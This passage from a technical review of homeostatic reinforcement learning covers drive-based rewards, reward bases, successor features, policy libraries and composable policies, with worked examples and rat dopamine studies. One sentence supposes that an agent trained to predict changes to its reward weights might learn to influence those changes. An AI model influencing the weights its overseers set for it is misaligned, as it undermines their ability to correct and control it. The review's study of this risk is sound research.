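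Exploration is also harder, because an agent that has found water must keep drinking while it looks for food. In work the review describes, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. The results suggest that this division makes learning more efficient in complex environments. Other homeostatic agents in the review learn from images or control continuous movements, and one system works in the real world. In one simulation, an agent learned to move its whole body only because it had to reach food. Gutkin helped create the theory, so the review's optimism about it isn't independent.

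### Agents that share a drive

An agent's drive can include another agent's needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) presents a simple model of an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each have either high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, can act, and it chooses between eating and passing food to its partner. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

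A possessor that cared only about its own energy rarely passed food, even when it could observe its partner's energy. When Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own, it passed food often and the runs became long. But it couldn't see when the partner needed food, so it passed too much. A possessor that shared its partner's drive and could see the partner's energy learned to pass food selectively when that energy was low.

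This result follows almost directly from the drive values. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. If an agent with high energy passes food instead of eating it, it takes a one-in-ten risk that its drive will rise by about 2.9, an average increase of 0.29. It gains nothing in return unless its partner's drive also counts. If that drive counts at half weight, feeding a hungry partner gains 1.47. A designer who gives an agent information about somebody's condition therefore doesn't also give it a reason to improve that condition.

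In further experiments, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from the partner's outward expression. It learned how its own energy related to its own expression, then applied this to the partner. The method relied on both agents expressing energy in the same way, which a robot and a person would not do.

### A changing reward or a larger state

As with an adjustable penalty weight, a designer can describe the agent's reward for food as changing as it eats, or treat the reward function as fixed and include the food level in the state. Millidge accepts that the two descriptions are formally equivalent. But because the food level depends on what the agent did earlier, the fixed version amounts to a reward over whole histories, which he considers much harder to compute with. He attributes any safety benefit to the negative feedback, which is present under both descriptions. The more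 the agent has of something, the less it gains from getting more, so other goals take over.

He is right that the benefit comes from negative feedback, because a reward that rose with each success would change just as much and would drive the agent further in the same direction. But an agent with negative feedback still maximises a fixed function of the larger state, and it could go to great lengths to make sure its level stays at 10. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is safer in practice.

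The choice of description matters more for learning. With 100 locations, 20 food levels and 20 water levels, an agent that stores a value for every combination needs 40,000 entries for each action instead of 100. Much of this is redundant because, as Keramati and Gutkin point out, hunger doesn't change where a step to the left leads. Yoshida and colleagues suggest another way to make learning easier. People can predict when they will be hungry without knowing where they will find food, and an agent could likewise plan with a model of its own body while learning about the world by trial and error.

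Laurencon and colleagues let their agent observe its deviations from the set points instead of the levels. This could make a goal easier to change after training. If the designer moves the set point from 10 to 12, an agent at level 10 observes a deviation of −2, which it has encountered before. It would respond correctly as long as nothing else in its body or surroundings depended on the absolute level.

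### A target for the total

Some goals concern a total, such as collecting exactly three apples. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, handle these by adding a running count, the stock, to the state. After a reward r, the stock c becomes

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the stock is its starting value plus the rewards received so far. The designer starts the stock at −3, gives a reward of 1 for each apple and trains the agent to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. If the designer then starts the trained agent with a stock of −2, it collects two apples. With discounting, later apples count for less, and dividing the stock by γ at each step accounts for this. When γ is 0.9, an agent that starts at −3 and picks an apple on its first step has a stock of −2.22 instead of −2.

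An ordinary value function can't support this goal because it stores only the average future reward. Suppose one policy always collects three apples and another collects none or six with equal probability. Both average three, but the second misses the target by three every time. The method therefore estimates the whole distribution of future reward. Dynamic programming improves these estimates by looking one step ahead at a time, and the agent picks the action whose distribution, added to the current stock, best meets the goal.

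Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this works for the absolute distance from a target, even in endless tasks, if the agent discounts. For the squared distance, they prove it only for tasks of limited length, because a square gets steeper without limit and a small error in the predicted total can become a large error in the objective. They don't know whether the method fails in such cases. This gap doesn't affect the squared drive of Keramati and Gutkin, which scores the level at every step instead of the final total.

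The stock can also have several entries, one for each kind of reward, and Ávila Pires and colleagues list homeostatic regulation as one of its uses. They trained a single agent that could reach different target scores in the video game Pong, depending on how the stock was set. A designer can therefore change this kind of target without retraining, at least within a range the agent has learned to handle.

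### Limits on repeating an action

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, 2025) proposes limits on the agent's own actions. Hormesis is the pattern in which a small dose does good and a large one does harm. The proposal also draws on opponent-process theory from psychology, in which a pleasant experience sets off a weaker but longer-lasting unpleasant reaction. If someone repeats the experience before the reaction fades, the reactions build up, so a behaviour may be good once a day and harmful once an hour.

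The agent would keep a database of these two reactions for a range of behaviours. Before acting, it lists possible actions and estimates the reactions to each one from similar behaviours in the database, or asks a person if it finds none. It then simulates repeating each action to find the best frequency or count, and the point beyond which repetition does more harm than good. It carries out the action with the best combination of the two, then reassesses its situation.

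Henry gives the example of an office worker who wants five paperclips. If each extra clip is worth a fixed amount less than the last, the total benefit peaks at five clips and falls to zero by about ten. The limit rises if the worker needs more clips over time. Henry presents the method as a solution to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns all matter into them.

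The method could stop an agent that makes clips one by one, but it limits behaviours as the database describes them. Building a paperclip factory would therefore count as building one factory, however many clips the factory makes. A homeostatic reward based on the number of clips in the office would cover every clip there, whoever or whatever made it, but not clips kept elsewhere.

### Trading against a hungry agent

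A common objection to preferences that change with internal state is that other people can make money from them. Suppose the agent with a set point of 10 also values coins, at one point each, and is full with six spare units of food. Eating them now would increase its drive, so if it considers only its present state, it will sell them for one coin. By the next day its level has fallen to 4, and six units of food would reduce its drive from 36 to zero, so it will pay up to 36 coins for them. A trader who buys the food for one coin and sells it back for 30 makes a profit of 29, and the agent is no better fed than if it had kept its food. If the agent receives six more units every day, the trader can keep doing this.

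Millidge acknowledges this problem but doesn't consider it serious, because the trader has to wait for the agent to get hungry again. The wait limits how often the trader can profit, but not how much he makes each time, which could be up to 35 coins in this example. The wait may also be short, since a controller might change a software agent's reward weights every few seconds, while hunger takes hours to return. A trader who deals with a thousand such agents wouldn't have to wait for any one of them. He might also create the need himself, as a bar does by serving salted peanuts.

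A better defence is to include both the agent's food level and its stored food in the state, so that its value estimates can account for future hunger. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the six spare units are worth 32.4 points even to a full agent that could not otherwise replace them, so it refuses the single coin. The agent lost money because it ignored a predictable change in its hunger, not because wanting to eat only when hungry is inconsistent.

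This defence fails if the agent discounts the future inconsistently. Keramati and Gutkin say that their argument for discounting also covers hyperbolic discounting, in which a day's delay matters more if it starts today than if it starts a year from now. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its choices as time passes, even with the enlarged state.

The defence also fails when people change the agent's weights in ways the agent hasn't learned to predict, because it will again sell at a low price before the change and buy back at a high price afterwards. Training the agent to predict these changes would protect it from the trader, but might also teach it how to influence the changes.

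## Recombining learned values when the reward weights change

After the penalty for a low battery doubled, the warehouse robot kept working on a low battery because its stored values still reflected the old penalty. An outer loop that adjusts reward weights from minute to minute needs a learner that can respond to the new weights without first relearning its values.

### Rats and the salt lever

Animals can sometimes recombine learned values when the reward weights change. Millidge's example was a salt experiment that he credited to Morrison and Berridge, though his later paper cites Robinson and Berridge. Robinson and Berridge described the experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid into the cage with a sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a solution about three times as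 salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third came before nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without salt. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. They had not tasted the solution in this state, so they could not have learned that they would now like it.

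Later that day the rats tasted the strong salt solution and mostly liked it. Several days later, when their sodium levels were normal again, they partly went back to avoiding the lever. Their last taste of the solution had been pleasant, so relying on the memory of that taste would not have led them to avoid it. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would also have failed the first test, because it would have avoided the salt lever until a few good tastes raised its estimate of the lever's value.

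### One value function for each component

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a small change to temporal-difference learning that would produce this behaviour. They write the reward in state x as a weighted sum of components, such as food, water and salt:

r(x) = m₁r₁(x) + m₂r₂(x) + …

Each rᵢ is a reward basis, and mᵢ is its current weight. The agent learns a separate value function for each basis, using the ordinary update:

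Vᵢ(x) ← Vᵢ(x) + α [ rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x) ]

The weights do not appear in this update. They come in only when the agent needs an overall value to act on:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

To see why this works, write the overall value as the expected sum of discounted rewards and group the terms by component:

V(x) = E[ Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ(x) + γ Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ(x′) + … ] = Σᵢ mᵢ E[ rᵢ(x) + γrᵢ(x′) + … ] = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

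The second step moves the weights outside the expectation, which is valid only if they stay the same at every future time step. The expectation must also describe the same behaviour throughout.

Suppose the warehouse robot learned this way while it was never recharging. From a low battery, working leads to discounted totals of 10 parcels and 3.448 dead batteries. Recharging once and then never again leads to 9 parcels and 2.793 dead batteries. With a penalty of 1 per dead battery, working is worth 6.55 and recharging 6.21, as before. With a penalty of 2, working is worth 3.10 and recharging 3.41, so the robot recharges the next time its battery is low, without any further learning.

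Where the weights enter the calculation affects whether a model has to relearn when they change. Millidge and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one that also learns a value for each component but multiplies the reward by the current need during learning. The two models behave identically as long as needs stay constant. When a need changes, the earlier model has to experience the reward again because its stored values already include the old weight.

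In Millidge and colleagues' simulation of the salt experiment, the agent learned how much salt to expect after each lever. The weight on salt was −1 during training and 0.5 after the simulated injection, which changed the value of the expected salt from negative to positive. They chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation doesn't independently predict how strong the attraction should be. They also assume that rats are born with a value function for salt.

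The change of sign is easier to justify. They suggest making each weight proportional to the set point minus the current level, so the weight on salt is negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little, even in an animal that has never been short of salt before.

### A test in a small room

Millidge and colleagues compared three agents in a simulated room of 6 by 6 squares containing three objects. Only one object was valuable at a time, and which one it was changed every so often. When an agent reached the valuable object, it started again from a random square.

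One agent used reward bases and another used plain temporal-difference learning. The third used a successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For every pair of states, it stores how often an agent that starts in the first state is expected to visit the second, with later visits counting for less. Suppose an agent at the door expects 0.8 discounted visits to the food square and 0.3 to the water square. If food has a value of 5 and water 1, the door has a value of 4.3. If food's value then changes to 1 and water's to 5, the agent can use the same expected visits to calculate the door's new value of 2.3.

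The reward-basis and successor agents performed about equally well over a wide range of settings, and both did better than the plain agent, which had to relearn its values after each reversal. The reward-basis agent stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, and the successor agent stored 36 × 36 = 1,296. With 1,000 squares, the reward-basis agent would store 3,000 numbers and the successor agent 1,000,000.

The extra numbers in the successor representation let an agent value any new reward that depends on its location. If the designer rewards standing in a particular corner, this agent can calculate the new values at once, while the reward-basis agent has to learn a fourth value function. Without further learning, the reward-basis agent can therefore respond only to changes in the weights of components its designer chose beforehand.

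Both flexible agents still needed some retraining after each reversal. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to errors in the values the agents learned from limited experience. But even perfect estimates would have left a problem, because the values an agent learns while heading for one object assume that it will keep heading for that object.

### The sum is exact only for a fixed policy

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left gives it 1 unit of food. Going right leads to a second choice, between 3 units of water and 3 of salt. In training the agent takes water and salt equally often, and there is no discounting. It learns that left leads to 1 unit of food, and that right leads on average to 1.5 units of water and 1.5 of salt.

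The outer loop now sets the weights to 2 for food, 1 for water and 0 for salt. Left is worth 2 and right appears to be worth 1.5, so the agent goes left. But if it went right and then chose water, it would earn 3. The agent would pick water if it started at the second choice, because its values there are correct. Its values at the fork are still based on choosing salt on half its visits to the second choice.

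A successor representation has the same problem, since it would record that going right leads to water half the time. The derivation by Millidge and colleagues shows that the sum gives the exact value, under the new weights, of continuing to behave as the agent did when it learned. It does not support their broader claim that the method generalises instantly to the optimal value function for any new weights.

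Further learning can correct the values at the fork, but only if the agent sometimes goes right. Each time it goes right and takes water, its estimates for going right move towards 3 units of water and no salt. This learning makes its values worse if the outer loop then sets the weight on water to 0 and the weight on salt to 1. Going right then appears to be worth nothing, so the agent goes left for a reward of 2 when it could have had 3.

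After its penalty changed, the warehouse robot happened to choose the right action, but it valued recharging at 3.41, when the true value of always recharging is 4.74. The lower figure is the value of recharging once and then never again. This error does no harm as long as the robot only compares actions, but an outer loop that used the robot's value estimates as a measurement would get the wrong number.

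The derivation also assumed constant weights, but homeostatic weights change as the agent's needs are met. Suppose the weight on food is the set point of 10 minus the current level. At level 8 the weight is 2, so an agent facing ten units of food values them at 20, even though it will be full after two. At level 10 the weight is zero and the agent places no value on stored food, so a trader could exploit this agent too. Combining reward bases therefore lets an agent respond to changes in its needs only after they happen.

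### Successor features and a library of policies

Eight years before the reward-bases paper, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, had worked on the same problem and found a partial remedy. They describe each step by a list of features φ and define the reward as the features multiplied by a list of weights w and added up. The successor features ψ of an action are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows a given policy π. The value of the action is then

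Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

If the features are the components of the reward, this is the reward-bases calculation applied to actions. Barreto and colleagues illustrate changing weights with hunger and thirst, and with a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

Successor features on their own have the same fixed-policy limit. To get around it, Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies and choose between them with a rule they call generalised policy improvement:

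π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

At each step, the agent uses the current weights to evaluate every available action under every stored policy. It scores each action by its highest value under any policy, then takes the action with the highest score. The policy that determines the choice can therefore change from one step to the next.

Suppose the library contains one policy that always takes water at the second choice and one that always takes salt. With weights of 2 for food, 1 for water and 0 for salt, going right at the fork is worth 3 under the water policy and 0 under the salt policy. The higher value, 3, exceeds the 2 available on the left, so the agent goes right and then takes water. If the weights on water and salt are swapped, it goes right and takes salt, again without retraining.

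This rule extends a classic result by Richard Bellman. He showed that if an agent always picks the action with the highest value under some policy, it does at least as well as that policy. Barreto and colleagues prove the same for a whole set of policies. If none of the stored estimates is wrong by more than ε, then in every state and for every action

Q(new policy) ≥ maxᵢ Q(policy i) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

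With exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. It can be better than all of them if different policies are best in different states. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.1 in the estimates could lower its return by up to 2 points.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies in its library. If the library held just the salt policy, the agent at the fork would still go left. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy, provided that each stored policy is the best one for some earlier set of weights wⱼ:

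loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × ( φₘₐₓ × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here φₘₐₓ is the largest norm of the feature vector for any action, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the current weights and an earlier set. The closer the current weights are to a set the agent has already solved for, the smaller its maximum loss.

The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose the warehouse robot has a single stored policy, which is best at a penalty of 1, and the penalty rises to 2. The distance between the weights is 1 and φₘₐₓ is about 1.12, so with exact estimates the theorem bounds the loss at about 22 points, even though no robot could earn more than 10 points if its battery never died. The actual loss is zero, because a robot using the recombined values recharges when its battery is low and works when it is full, which is the best policy. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how closely to space the stored policies.

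Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a policy only when the current weights are far enough from all earlier ones and, once memory is full, replacing the policy whose weights are closest to the current ones. Other researchers have continued this work. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) is about which policies to store. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines the resulting policy as a function of the state and the weights, so an outer loop can supply new weights at any step.

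In their main test, Barreto and colleagues had an agent cross four rooms to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards for the three types of object changed at random 250 times, once every 20,000 steps. Their agent's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as an ordinary learner.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 targets and tested it on 8 others. Its performance on the untrained targets improved as it practised the trained ones. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the components it would need in the test. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) showed that some guarantee is possible even when the features can't express the new reward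 exactly.

The library takes more memory and computation. Three value functions for each of three policies would need 324 numbers in the 6 by 6 room instead of 108, and the agent would have to compare all the policies at every step. The designer also needs to know roughly which weights the outer loop will produce.

### A separate learner for each need

A designer can give each need its own learner, as Dulberg and colleagues did, instead of storing policies for different mixtures of needs. Millidge and colleagues mention theoretical work that also found advantages in separate modules when an agent must collect several resources.

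In a modular agent, the water learner can estimate how much water the agent would get if that learner chose every action from then on. Its estimate for going right at the fork would be 3 units of water, however often the agent had taken salt. This avoids the error that occurred with the reward bases. But if the agent adds the learners' weighted estimates, it can make the opposite error and overvalue going right, because the water and salt estimates each assume that their own learner will make the second choice, and only one of them can.

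The table gives the value of each direction at the fork under two sets of weights.

| Method | Food 2, water 1, salt 0 | Food 2, water 0.5, salt 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward bases learned from even sampling | left 2, right 1.5 | left 2, right 1.5 |
| Separate learners, weighted and added | left 2, right 3 | left 2, right 3 |
| Generalised policy improvement with a water and a salt policy | left 2, right 3 | left 2, right 1.5 |
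| True best value | left 2, right 3 | left 2, right 1.5 |

With the second set of weights, the modular agent goes right, where it estimates a value of 3 but gets 1.5. Letting the most urgent learner choose alone would fix this case, since the food learner would have the highest value, 2, but it would fail in others. Suppose food and water both have a weight of 1, and the agent can go to a place with three units of food or one with two units of each. The food learner has the highest single estimate, 3, and takes the agent to the first place, although the second is worth 4.

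### Errors for food and errors for drink

If animals learn a separate value for each component of reward, different dopamine neurons should respond to errors about different kinds of reward. In the standard account, they all signal much the same temporal-difference error. Millidge and colleagues looked for these differences in Lak and colleagues' recordings from a monkey viewing pictures that predicted either juice or banana. They knew of no other published data that would allow the test.

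Of the 19 neurons, 7 responded differently to value depending on whether the reward was juice or banana. When the researchers shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times, they never found as many. One neuron fired more for larger amounts of juice but dropped below its resting rate when the picture signalled the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. The sample is very small and comes from one animal, and Millidge and colleagues call the result preliminary.

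Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of errors, which rules out the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron carries the error for one component. The researchers simulated a network whose dopamine neurons carried random mixtures, and it still learned the right values. But the monkey wanted both rewards throughout, so the recordings don't show whether a change in need changes the weights.

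In another experiment, rats could press levers for food or sugar, and researchers let them fill up on one of the two. The next time the lever for that reward appeared, it produced a smaller dopamine response than the other lever, before the rats had received the reward from it again. The reward-bases model reproduces this pattern, though Millidge and colleagues fitted two weights to only eight data points. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) also found that filling rats up quickly reduced the dopamine response to a food cue without any new pairing of the cue with food. They attribute these changes to both model-based and model-free mechanisms.

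### Predicting the outcome and judging it afresh

Dayan, who introduced the successor representation, and Berridge, who helped run the salt experiment, explain the rats' behaviour differently. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014), they argue that the lever makes the rat expect a salty taste and that the brain works out how good this taste would be in the rat's present state, which makes their account model-based.

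Dayan and Berridge's main argument is that the change affected only the salt lever. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed that bodily state adjusts a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue again. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the brain adds to this value the logarithm of a factor that grows with need, which can turn a negative value positive. But something must limit this adjustment to the salt lever rather than the other two. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the brain must store which outcome each lever predicts.

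Reward bases also store that information, as an expected amount of salt. When a single cue comes just before a single outcome, learning how much salt will follow is little different from learning that salt will follow. Millidge and colleagues ignored future rewards in their simulation of the experiment. The salt result is therefore good evidence against a single stored value, but it doesn't help much in choosing between these two explanations. Millidge and colleagues don't deny that mammals also use model-based learning.

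One argument for reward bases is that insects can adjust to their needs without a cortex. Fruit flies have separate dopamine neurons for sugar and water, in compartments that resemble the model's separate value functions. However, the model Dayan and Berridge have in mind may be very simple too. In its most basic form, which goes back to Pavlov, a cue activates some of the same sensory regions as the outcome it predicts, with no search through future possibilities.

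Experiments with more than one step should be more informative. Dayan and Berridge cite studies in which animals learned that one cue predicted food, and then that a second cue predicted the first. Changing the value of the food immediately affected responses to the first cue but had less effect on responses to the second. This is hard to explain with reward bases, because temporal-difference learning would pass the prediction of food back to the second cue, where a new weight should affect it just as much. It is also hard to explain with full planning, which would follow the chain from one cue to the next. Dayan and Berridge report that the researchers who did the studies explained the result by proposing that the second cue triggers a learned response directly.

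Another test is to teach an animal cues for two equally nourishing foods, then make it ill after it eats one of them. If it immediately avoids only the cue for that food, a single value function for food can't explain the change. Defenders of reward bases could add a basis for each flavour, but with enough bases the model becomes hard to distinguish from one that predicts particular outcomes.

The rival account can also explain results that seem to count against it. After long training, animals sometimes keep responding to a cue for a food that has lost its value, which usually counts as evidence of model-free habit. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the animal may have come to predict tasty food in general rather than a particular food, so a change in one food's value no longer affects the prediction.

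Learned actions may also differ from reactions to cues. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived, although in other studies rats immediately pressed a lever associated with salt. If the immediate change is limited to approaching and nibbling a cue, the experiment is weaker support for an artificial agent that has to choose among actions.

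Researchers could use the fork as an experiment by training thirsty and salt-deprived animals to take water and salt equally often, then changing the animals' needs and watching which way they first went. An animal with one set of reward bases should go left, while an animal that plans or has a library of policies should go right. To separate the last two, researchers could place the animal at the second choice, let it discover that the water was gone, and then return it to the fork. A planner should now go left, while an animal relying on stored values would still tend to go right until it had made the trip again. They would have to run this test soon after the discovery, because a resting brain may use its model of the world to update its stored values.

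## Policies that can be blended or given a new objective as input

Reward bases and successor features work only if the agent compares values while it acts, which many agents in use do not do. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak, a fusion device that confines hot gas with magnets. The network turns 92 sensor readings into voltage commands for 19 coil circuits ten thousand times a second. The reward and value estimates are calculated only in the simulator where the policy learns, so changing a reward weight during an experiment on the real machine would have no effect.

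Besides sensor readings, the policy receives targets that the operator can change during a run, such as where 32 points on the plasma's edge should lie and how much current the plasma should carry. The operator can, for example, stretch the plasma and then shift it. But Tracey and colleagues train each policy for one experiment, with a sequence of targets they choose beforehand, so it may not follow a sequence improvised during the run. The operator also can't change the trade-offs between targets, because they are not an input. If a physicist decides that the plasma's shape matters more than its current, the policy needs further training with a new reward, whereas an engineer can retune the weights of a conventional controller directly.

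An outer loop can therefore change a running policy's objective only through an input, or a way of combining policies, that the designer has built in.

### Problems whose solutions add up

*Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that the best values for the sum of two reward functions are not, in general, the sum of the best values for each. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) describes a class of problems in which a different sum does work.

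In these problems the agent has a default behaviour, p(x′|x), which gives the probability of each next state x′ if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose other probabilities, u(x′|x), but receives a penalty for departing from the default. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(u/p) with next states drawn from u. If the default is equally likely to go left or right, the penalty for always going left is log 2, or about 0.69 points. A run ends when the agent reaches one of several final states, each with its own reward.

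At each step the agent maximises the average value of the next state minus the cost of departure. The most it can achieve is log Σ p(x′|x) exp(v(x′)), where v is the value. Taking exponentials of both sides and writing z for exp(v) gives

z(x) = exp(r(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

Here r(x) is the reward for passing through state x. (Todorov uses costs instead of rewards, which reverses the signs.) This equation is linear in z, whereas the usual equation for the best value contains a maximum over actions. Given z, the best policy moves the agent from x to x′ with probability proportional to p(x′|x)z(x′).

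The method can solve the fork where the reward bases failed, in which left led to food and right led to a choice between water and salt. Suppose the default policy gives each option equal probability at every choice. With the same weights as before, the final rewards are 2 for food, 3 for water and 0 for salt. Going left has a z of e², or 7.4. Going right has a z of (e³ + e⁰)/2, or 10.5, which corresponds to a value of 2.36. The agent therefore prefers right, even though the default policy would choose salt half the time there. If the weights on water and salt are swapped, the same default probabilities again give the correct answer without any learning.

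However, the preference is weak, and the agent goes right only 59% of the time. Multiplying all the rewards by 5 makes the penalty for departure matter less and raises this figure to 99%.

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) proposes that the brain plans in a similar way, using a stored map of where its default behaviour leads. In simulated trees of seven successive two-way choices with random costs, an agent whose default was to choose at random found paths with an average cost close to the lowest possible. The agent's choices remain biased towards the default, and Piray and Daw use this bias to explain habits and slips of action.

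### What can be added, and what cannot

Todorov's composition result applies to a group of problems with the same default behaviour, the same rewards along the way and the same final states. Only the final rewards R differ. If the exponentiated final rewards of a new problem are a weighted sum of the old ones,

exp(R) = w₁exp(R₁) + w₂exp(R₂)

then z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ in every state, because the equation for z is linear. The best policy for the new problem is a mixture of the old policies, in which policy k has a share of

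wₖzₖ(x) / (w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x))

The shares depend on the state. With equal weights, the first policy's share is 91% in a state where z is 20 for the first problem and 2 for the second.

Millidge describes the result more loosely in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. He writes that a linear combination of two policies is the optimal policy for a linear combination of their reward functions, though he adds that the problems concerned are a very restricted class. The difference matters even within that class. Suppose a robot can finish at a left shelf, a right shelf or a bench between them, and its default is to pick one at random. Two tasks have these final rewards:

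| Place | Task A | Task B | Average reward | Combined by exponentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left shelf | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Bench | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right shelf | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |

If the designer wants the two tasks to count equally, the robot should favour the bench, and the best policy for the average reward goes there 58% of the time. An equal mixture of the two policies goes to the bench 27% of the time and to each shelf 37%. This mixture is the best policy for the objective in the last column, where doing very well at either task counts for more than doing fairly well at both. An outer loop that balanced two needs by mixing policies this way would tend to satisfy one need rather than both.

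*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) covers a wider family of problems, including one case in which ordinary weighted sums of final costs give weighted sums of values. In that case, the equation involves no optimisation and only computes the value of the default behaviour. Because the values describe a fixed policy, they add up, as reward bases do.

The composition rule also requires tasks to share the same rewards until the end of a run. It can't handle a change in the warehouse robot's penalty, because that penalty applies whenever the battery dies. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) names as the key condition that the controls must act in the same directions as the noise. The robot doesn't meet this condition because it can't choose how likely its battery is to die while it works. According to *Composing value functions in reinforcement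 learning* (2019), researchers had until then applied the framework only to problems with known dynamics and a table of states. The table can be large, though. Todorov's preliminary model of arm movements had about 20 million states, and his program solved it in under two minutes.

### Averaging action values

The method in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) combines policies only approximately, but it works with neural networks and unknown dynamics. Its agents earn a bonus for acting unpredictably (entropy), which has much the same effect as a penalty for departing from a random default. Each agent learns an action value Q for its own task and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. To combine two tasks, the designer averages their action values.

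If the robot picks one of the three places in a single step, the average is exact, and the robot goes to the bench 58% of the time. The average is no longer exact if the robot must first choose between the bench and a room containing both shelves. With α at 1, the room's value is 4.02 under each task, because each value is calculated as if the robot will go on to the shelf with a reward of 4 for that task. The average is therefore also 4.02, compared with 3 for the bench, and the robot enters the room 73% of the time. But the averaged reward at either shelf is only 2, so the room's true value is 2.69, including the bonus for unpredictability.

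The overestimate of 1.33 comes entirely from disagreement between the two policies inside the room:

overestimate = −log Σₐ √(π₁(a) π₂(a))

One policy takes the left shelf 98% of the time and the other takes the right shelf 98% of the time, so the sum is only 0.27. If they agreed completely, the sum would be 1 and the error zero. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the average never underestimates the true value, and that it overestimates by at most the discounted disagreement added up along the worst possible path. They also bound the reward the combined policy can lose. They expect both bounds to be loose. The bounds are infinite for policies that always pick a single action, unless the policies are identical, so they recommend more random policies.

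Their simulated test only partly supports this recommendation. The researchers trained a robot arm to push a cylinder to a given horizontal or vertical position, then combined pairs of these skills. For three combined targets, averaging the soft values left the cylinder 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 units from the target. An ordinary method with deterministic policies was not much worse, at 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09 units. A third method, which forces action values into a simple quadratic shape, did best on one target, at 0.02, and worst on another, at 0.43.

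On a physical robot arm, Haarnoja and colleagues combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. In ten attempts each, the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks three times, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten attempts. These tasks are a favourable case for combining policies because the arm can fully satisfy both.

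Their method also requires training a new network to pick actions from the averaged values. This training is quick and needs no new experience, but it would have to be repeated after every change of weights. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, avoid it by drawing candidate actions from the stored policies and choosing among them according to the combined values.

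Hunt and colleagues also learn the overestimate and subtract it. During training, a separate network learns how much the two policies will differ after each action, for every possible mixture of the two tasks. With perfect estimates, the corrected values give the best policy for any mixture. A version that needs less computation learns the correction only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) when one task has weight b and the other 1 − b, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 get 36% of the equal-weight correction.

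The tests used tasks like the one with the shelves and the bench, where each task gave a reward of 1 in its own place and both gave 0.75 in a shared place. A simple moving point did badly with uncorrected averages but went to the shared place with the correction. The correction also worked for a simulated arm with five joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight. The version that needs less computation did almost as well, except with the moving point. However, the correction gets much harder to learn with more than two tasks, and a homeostatic agent may have many needs.

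Generalised policy improvement, which picks the best action under any policy in a library, also failed with the moving point. It calculates the value of a step towards the shared place as if one of the stored policies will then take over, and either policy would turn back towards its own place. It succeeded with the ant, and its results depended noticeably on the size of the entropy bonus.

### Turning left and right at once

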